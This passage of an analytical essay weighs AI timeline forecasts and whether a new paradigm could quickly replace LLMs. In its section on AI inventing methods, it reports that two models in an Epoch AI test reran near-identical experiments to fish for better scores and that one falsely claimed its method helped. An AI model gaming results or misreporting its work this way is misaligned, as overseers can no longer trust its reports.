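People who have studied these questions in detail still disagree by more than a decade. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz at thezvi. He called METR's report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help.

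The forecasts differ partly because they cover different things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that most work requires. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore become extremely good at improving its own test scores in coding and mathematics while remaining a mediocre manager or negotiator, perhaps because there is little data to learn those jobs from. But a narrow system might discover a way to learn on the job, and it could then gain the broad capabilities quickly.

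Ege Erdil, an economist of AI whose work Cunningham and colleagues cite on the shortage of good data, expects a much longer wait. In a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

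## How soon a new paradigm could arrive and take over

The shorter of these forecasts mostly assume that today's methods will keep improving. Alexander argues in his second essay at Astral Codex Ten that forecasters can extrapolate from LLMs even if LLMs stall before AGI. He expects a successor to arrive soon, grow quickly on computing power that companies already own, and continue from where LLMs stopped. Lindy's law is evidence only for his estimate of when the successor will arrive, so his claims about how fast it will grow and where it will start need other evidence.

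### Dating the breakthroughs

Most of the dates on Alexander's list are about right, but some mark the year an idea caught on rather than the year someone first had it. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network that could learn, dates from 1957. Shun'ichi Amari trained a network with several layers in 1967. The 2010 date for modern deep learning falls between the 2006 papers that revived interest and the 2012 image-recognition contest. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI's GPT-1 came a year later.

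The last two dates in Alexander's list are much later than the inventions. He dates reinforcement learning from human feedback to 2022, but researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in June 2017, the same month as the transformer. He dates chain of thought to 2024, when OpenAI released o1, but Google researchers had described it in January 2022. The next paradigm may therefore already be a published method that few people use. If JEPA succeeds, a future version of the list might date it to 2030, eight years after LeCun proposed it.

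The usual gap between advances also depends on which ones count. The table uses Alexander's dates, with 1957 for the first neural networks.

| What counts as a paradigm | Gaps in years | Median gap | Average gap since 2010 | Years since the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to the transformer | 10, 43, 7 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Also instruction training (2022) | 10, 43, 7, 5 | 8.5 | 6 | 4 |
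| Also reasoning (2024) | 10, 43, 7, 5, 2 | 7 | 4.7 | 2 |

The gaps between advances on the list keep shrinking, and one reader at Astral Codex Ten thought a forecast should assume that this will continue. But part of the shrinkage comes from how people remember the past, because the list includes moderate recent advances and leaves out older ones of similar size. For example, it omits backpropagation, a method for calculating how to change each connection in a network, which became popular in 1986. Adding it would split the 43-year gap into gaps of 19 and 24 years.

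LeCun wouldn't count the advances of 2022 and 2024, because both still use LLMs, so the first row applies to critics like him. The last row applies to someone who thinks AGI needs only one more improvement as big as reasoning, and that person should expect the improvement much sooner.

### More researchers and harder discoveries

Alexander thinks that growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for the growing difficulty of discoveries. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of people working on it, a ratio they called research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity halved about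 every 10 years for chips and every 13 years for the American economy as a whole.

These figures could be misleading about new paradigms, because entirely new technologies may remain as easy to find as ever even if each one runs out of easy improvements. Bloom and colleagues tested an extreme version of this idea, in which all growth comes from inventing new kinds of product. On that assumption, American research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, because research effort had risen 23-fold while the economy's productivity was growing more slowly than before.

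Alexander accepted these findings in a 2018 Slate Star Codex essay, written after a conference about the research, and argued that nobody should have expected anything else. If a handful of early psychologists made ten great discoveries in a generation, we wouldn't expect today's hundred thousand psychologists to make a hundred thousand great discoveries. He concluded that steady progress normally takes an exponentially growing number of researchers, because the easy discoveries come first.

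So the study supports Alexander's claim about AI, but with a condition. In the model that Bloom and colleagues think fits their evidence, research gets harder as a technology advances, and steady progress follows the rule

growth rate of the technology = growth rate of research effort / β

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For chips, β is about 0.2, so research effort growing by 7% a year was enough for 35% growth in transistor density. If the number of chip researchers had stopped growing, the pace of improvement would have started to fall by about 7% a year. A large workforce isn't enough to keep the pace constant. It has to keep getting larger.

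AI research has met this condition so far. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, rose from 3,240 in 2017 to 21,575 in 2025, doubling about every three years. The number of researchers has probably grown more slowly, because each now submits more papers. But even doubling every six years would be about twice as fast as the economy-wide figure requires. The comparison is rough, since ideas may also run out faster in a field that advances as fast as AI.

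Newcomers to AI also seem to have more and more to learn before they can contribute. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents evidence of this growing "burden of knowledge" and adds that more resources could make up for it.

A harder problem for Alexander is that most of these people aren't looking for a new paradigm. He says that leading companies won't risk pursuing one while LLMs keep improving, and according to Kinniment and colleagues they are still improving rapidly. So not all of the growth in AI research counts towards finding a replacement, though some does, because people who set out to improve an existing product sometimes find something bigger. The inventors of the transformer, for example, were trying to make machine translation better and faster.

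At the 2018 conference, somebody asked Alexander whether science would stagnate once society ran out of people to turn into researchers. He replied that straight trend lines have often continued despite common-sense objections, and he mentioned a survey in which experts expected AI to be doing science in about thirty years. In the 2026 essay, he expects AI to expand the research workforce much sooner.

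### Can AI invent new methods?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to find out. Epoch chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

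Neither model's method came close to SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it had. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

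SDPO refines one stage of training and is a far smaller advance than the transformer. An AI that can't yet find a refinement like this is unlikely to supply the next paradigm by itself. But the test was a hard one, because Epoch compared the models with a human success. Plenty of human teams with the same budget would have found nothing, and such failures are rarely published. The results show that these two models weren't a dependable source of new methods, but not how they compare with a typical researcher.

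Newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Alexander thinks companies already have proposals for new paradigms, but if a model that knows the right proposal can still fail to make it work, having proposals doesn't guarantee a quick replacement.

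AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result. Agents wrote a paper on each of two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both papers. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who expects AI to automate much of engineering, writes in his newsletter Import AI that there is little evidence of AI producing "big paradigm-shifting insights".

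AI can still speed up the search by doing the routine work. In a survey by OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months, which would make six people with agents worth about as much as ten without them. A team that can test ideas faster can also reject bad ones faster. But Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI warn that the debate over how much AI researchers would accelerate progress relies on unreliable data, and recommend experiments to get better data.

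### From the transformer to ChatGPT

A new method also has to become useful. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but says companies spent most of that time scaling up. He concludes that the next paradigm could move faster because the computing power now exists.

The history supports only about half of this. The larger of the two original transformers took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, took 3.14 × 10²³, nearly 14,000 times as many. Companies with today's data centres could have made that jump at once, but at the time the jump took just under three years. ChatGPT appeared two and a half years later, in November 2022.

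In that second period, OpenAI learned how to make a text predictor do what people asked. GPT-3 could continue almost any passage, but it might follow a question with more questions. Researchers collected examples of good answers, asked people to rank the model's attempts, and trained the model to produce the kind those people preferred. The InstructGPT models came out in January 2022. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

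Computing power therefore didn't hold this step back. OpenAI had to discover that the step was worth taking, collect the human judgments and find a product that people wanted. It also improved the underlying models during those years, so scaling still accounted for some of the delay. Even the first three years weren't all spent waiting for chips, because nobody knew in 2017 that making transformers thousands of times larger would pay off.

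Reasoning models had a similar delay. Chain of thought began as a prompting method in January 2022, and OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason, more than two and a half years later, in September 2024. Once the method was known to work, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, within about four months of o1, which shows that copying a successful method can be very fast when the computing power exists.

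A successor to the transformer could go faster than either, because companies now know how to turn a raw model into an assistant and already have hundreds of millions of customers. Much of that knowledge would carry over to another text model, but less would carry over to a model that learns from video and plans a robot's movements. A delay of two or three years seems a better guess than the few months Alexander's essay suggests. With that delay, a breakthrough in 2029 would lead to a useful system in 2031 or 2032.

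### Would a new method suit today's chips?

Existing computing power helps a new method only if the method can use it. AI chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers because they do thousands of small calculations at the same time. The transformer suited these chips because it can process every word of a passage at once during training. Earlier language networks had to process a passage one word at a time, because each step depended on the result of the one before.

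In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this kind of luck the "hardware lottery". An idea can lose because the machines of its time don't suit it, and neural networks had to wait decades for suitable chips. The same could happen to the transformer's successor, since chipmakers now design chips around the transformer.

LeCun's JEPA should run on today's AI chips with little trouble, because it consists of deep networks that use the same kinds of calculation as current models. Marcus's hybrids would run their symbolic programs on ordinary processors, which data centres also contain. An AI that keeps learning on the job is a harder case. AI companies now serve many customers with identical copies of a model. A copy with a trillion one-byte parameters fills a terabyte of memory, and many users can share it. If a thousand companies each had a model that had learned different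 things, running them all at once would take a thousand terabytes of chip memory. One of Alexander's readers at Astral Codex Ten added that each company's version would have to start learning again whenever the developer released a better base model.

Engineers could reduce the cost by letting each customer's version change only a small fraction of the parameters. Whether that would be enough for real learning on the job depends on the method. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm might also avoid the problem, since he expects it to need surprisingly little computing power. If he is right, a bad match with today's chips would matter less, but the existing stock of chips, which Alexander's argument relies on, would also matter less.

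### Starting where LLMs stop

Alexander's boldest claim is that a new paradigm would probably begin where LLMs stop working and continue "at the same rate". Reasoning models are the best evidence for it. In November 2024, several news organisations reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI had released the reasoning model o1 two months earlier, and progress on METR's time horizon sped up.

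METR's trend since 2019 also covers the period when instruction training and tools that let models run code arrived. Anyone who extrapolates it already assumes that advances of this size will keep coming. So far they have, with no visible gaps in the trend.

But all of these advances were additions to the LLM. A reasoning model starts with everything its base model learned from trillions of words, so it could hardly start out less capable than that model. A system built on different principles might have to learn everything from scratch.

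Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, studied such changes in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted S-curves of technologies' performance against the effort put into them, and found that a new technology often starts below the level the old one has reached and overtakes it later. Companies that lead in the old technology tend to keep refining it for too long, because each year's investment in it still looks safer than a switch. For example, DuPont kept improving its nylon tyre cord, the fibre that strengthens tyres, while its rival Celanese overtook it with polyester.

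AI has examples of both patterns. The transformer beat the best translation systems in the paper that introduced it, and took less computing to train. When Google researchers applied transformers to images in 2020, the new networks did slightly worse than the established kind after training on about a million pictures, but better after training on 300 million. The researchers could report both results in the same paper because Google already had the pictures and the chips. This favours Alexander, because Foster's curves depend on effort rather than time, so a company that can spend heavily on a promising new technology can shorten the period when that technology lags behind the old one.

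If LLMs stop improving and their successor starts with a shorter time horizon, the time it needs to catch up is the number of times its horizon must double to match theirs, multiplied by the time each doubling takes.

| Successor's starting horizon | Time to catch up, doubling every 4 months | Time to catch up, doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Same as LLMs | None | None |
| One eighth as long | 12 months | 6 months |
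| One hundredth as long | 27 months | 13 months |
| One thousandth as long | 40 months | 20 months |

Alexander's "few months of confusion" fits the first row, or the second if the new paradigm improves very fast. Even the last row gives a delay of less than three and a half years, far short of decades of safety. But the calculation assumes that the right successor is already known, and searching for it could make the delay much longer.

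Alexander expects the search for a new paradigm to be quick because every leading company would switch to searching at once. They would have the money and the motive, but the search has already begun. OpenAI was working on reasoning before the reports of a slowdown, and LeCun has raised more than a billion dollars for world models while LLMs are still improving. If serious attempts are already under way and none has beaten LLMs, a sudden rush would add less than if nobody had tried.

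### Has part of the shift already happened?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus writes that much of the progress of recent months is likely due to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters, verification and harnesses, rather than bigger networks. A code interpreter runs the programs that a model writes. Verification checks an answer by fixed rules, as Lean does with a proof. A harness is the ordinary software around a model that passes it files, runs its commands and lets it retry after a mistake.

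If he is right, the leading companies have already made part of the change he spent years calling for, without abandoning LLMs or stopping for a decade of research. That would be a good example of the smooth transition Alexander predicts. It would also mean that the trend people credit to LLM scaling comes partly from hybrid systems, and is weaker evidence of how far LLMs could go alone.

METR's original study gives a reason to doubt the strongest version of his claim. Kwa and colleagues ran nearly all the models in the same simple harness, with the same ability to run code, and the newer models still completed much longer tasks. The tools alone can't explain that difference, so the networks must have become better at using them.

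Marcus could reply that symbolic tools also helped train those networks, because reinforcement learning in coding and mathematics relies on symbolic programs to check answers. This version of the claim is more plausible, but it makes it hard to divide the credit between the symbolic tools and the networks.

One of Marcus's readers concluded, more pessimistically, that progress will slow once models have all the tools they can use and the weaknesses of the underlying networks matter again. That could happen, but a hybrid can keep improving as long as people, or models, can write new tools and checks. It would struggle first with work that nobody knows how to check.

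Marcus doesn't consider today's hybrids complete, and they do little to answer the other critics. A harness can save a model's notes and run its programs, but it doesn't give the model the understanding of the physical world that LeCun wants. The network also still stops learning once it is released, while Byrnes wants it to continue.
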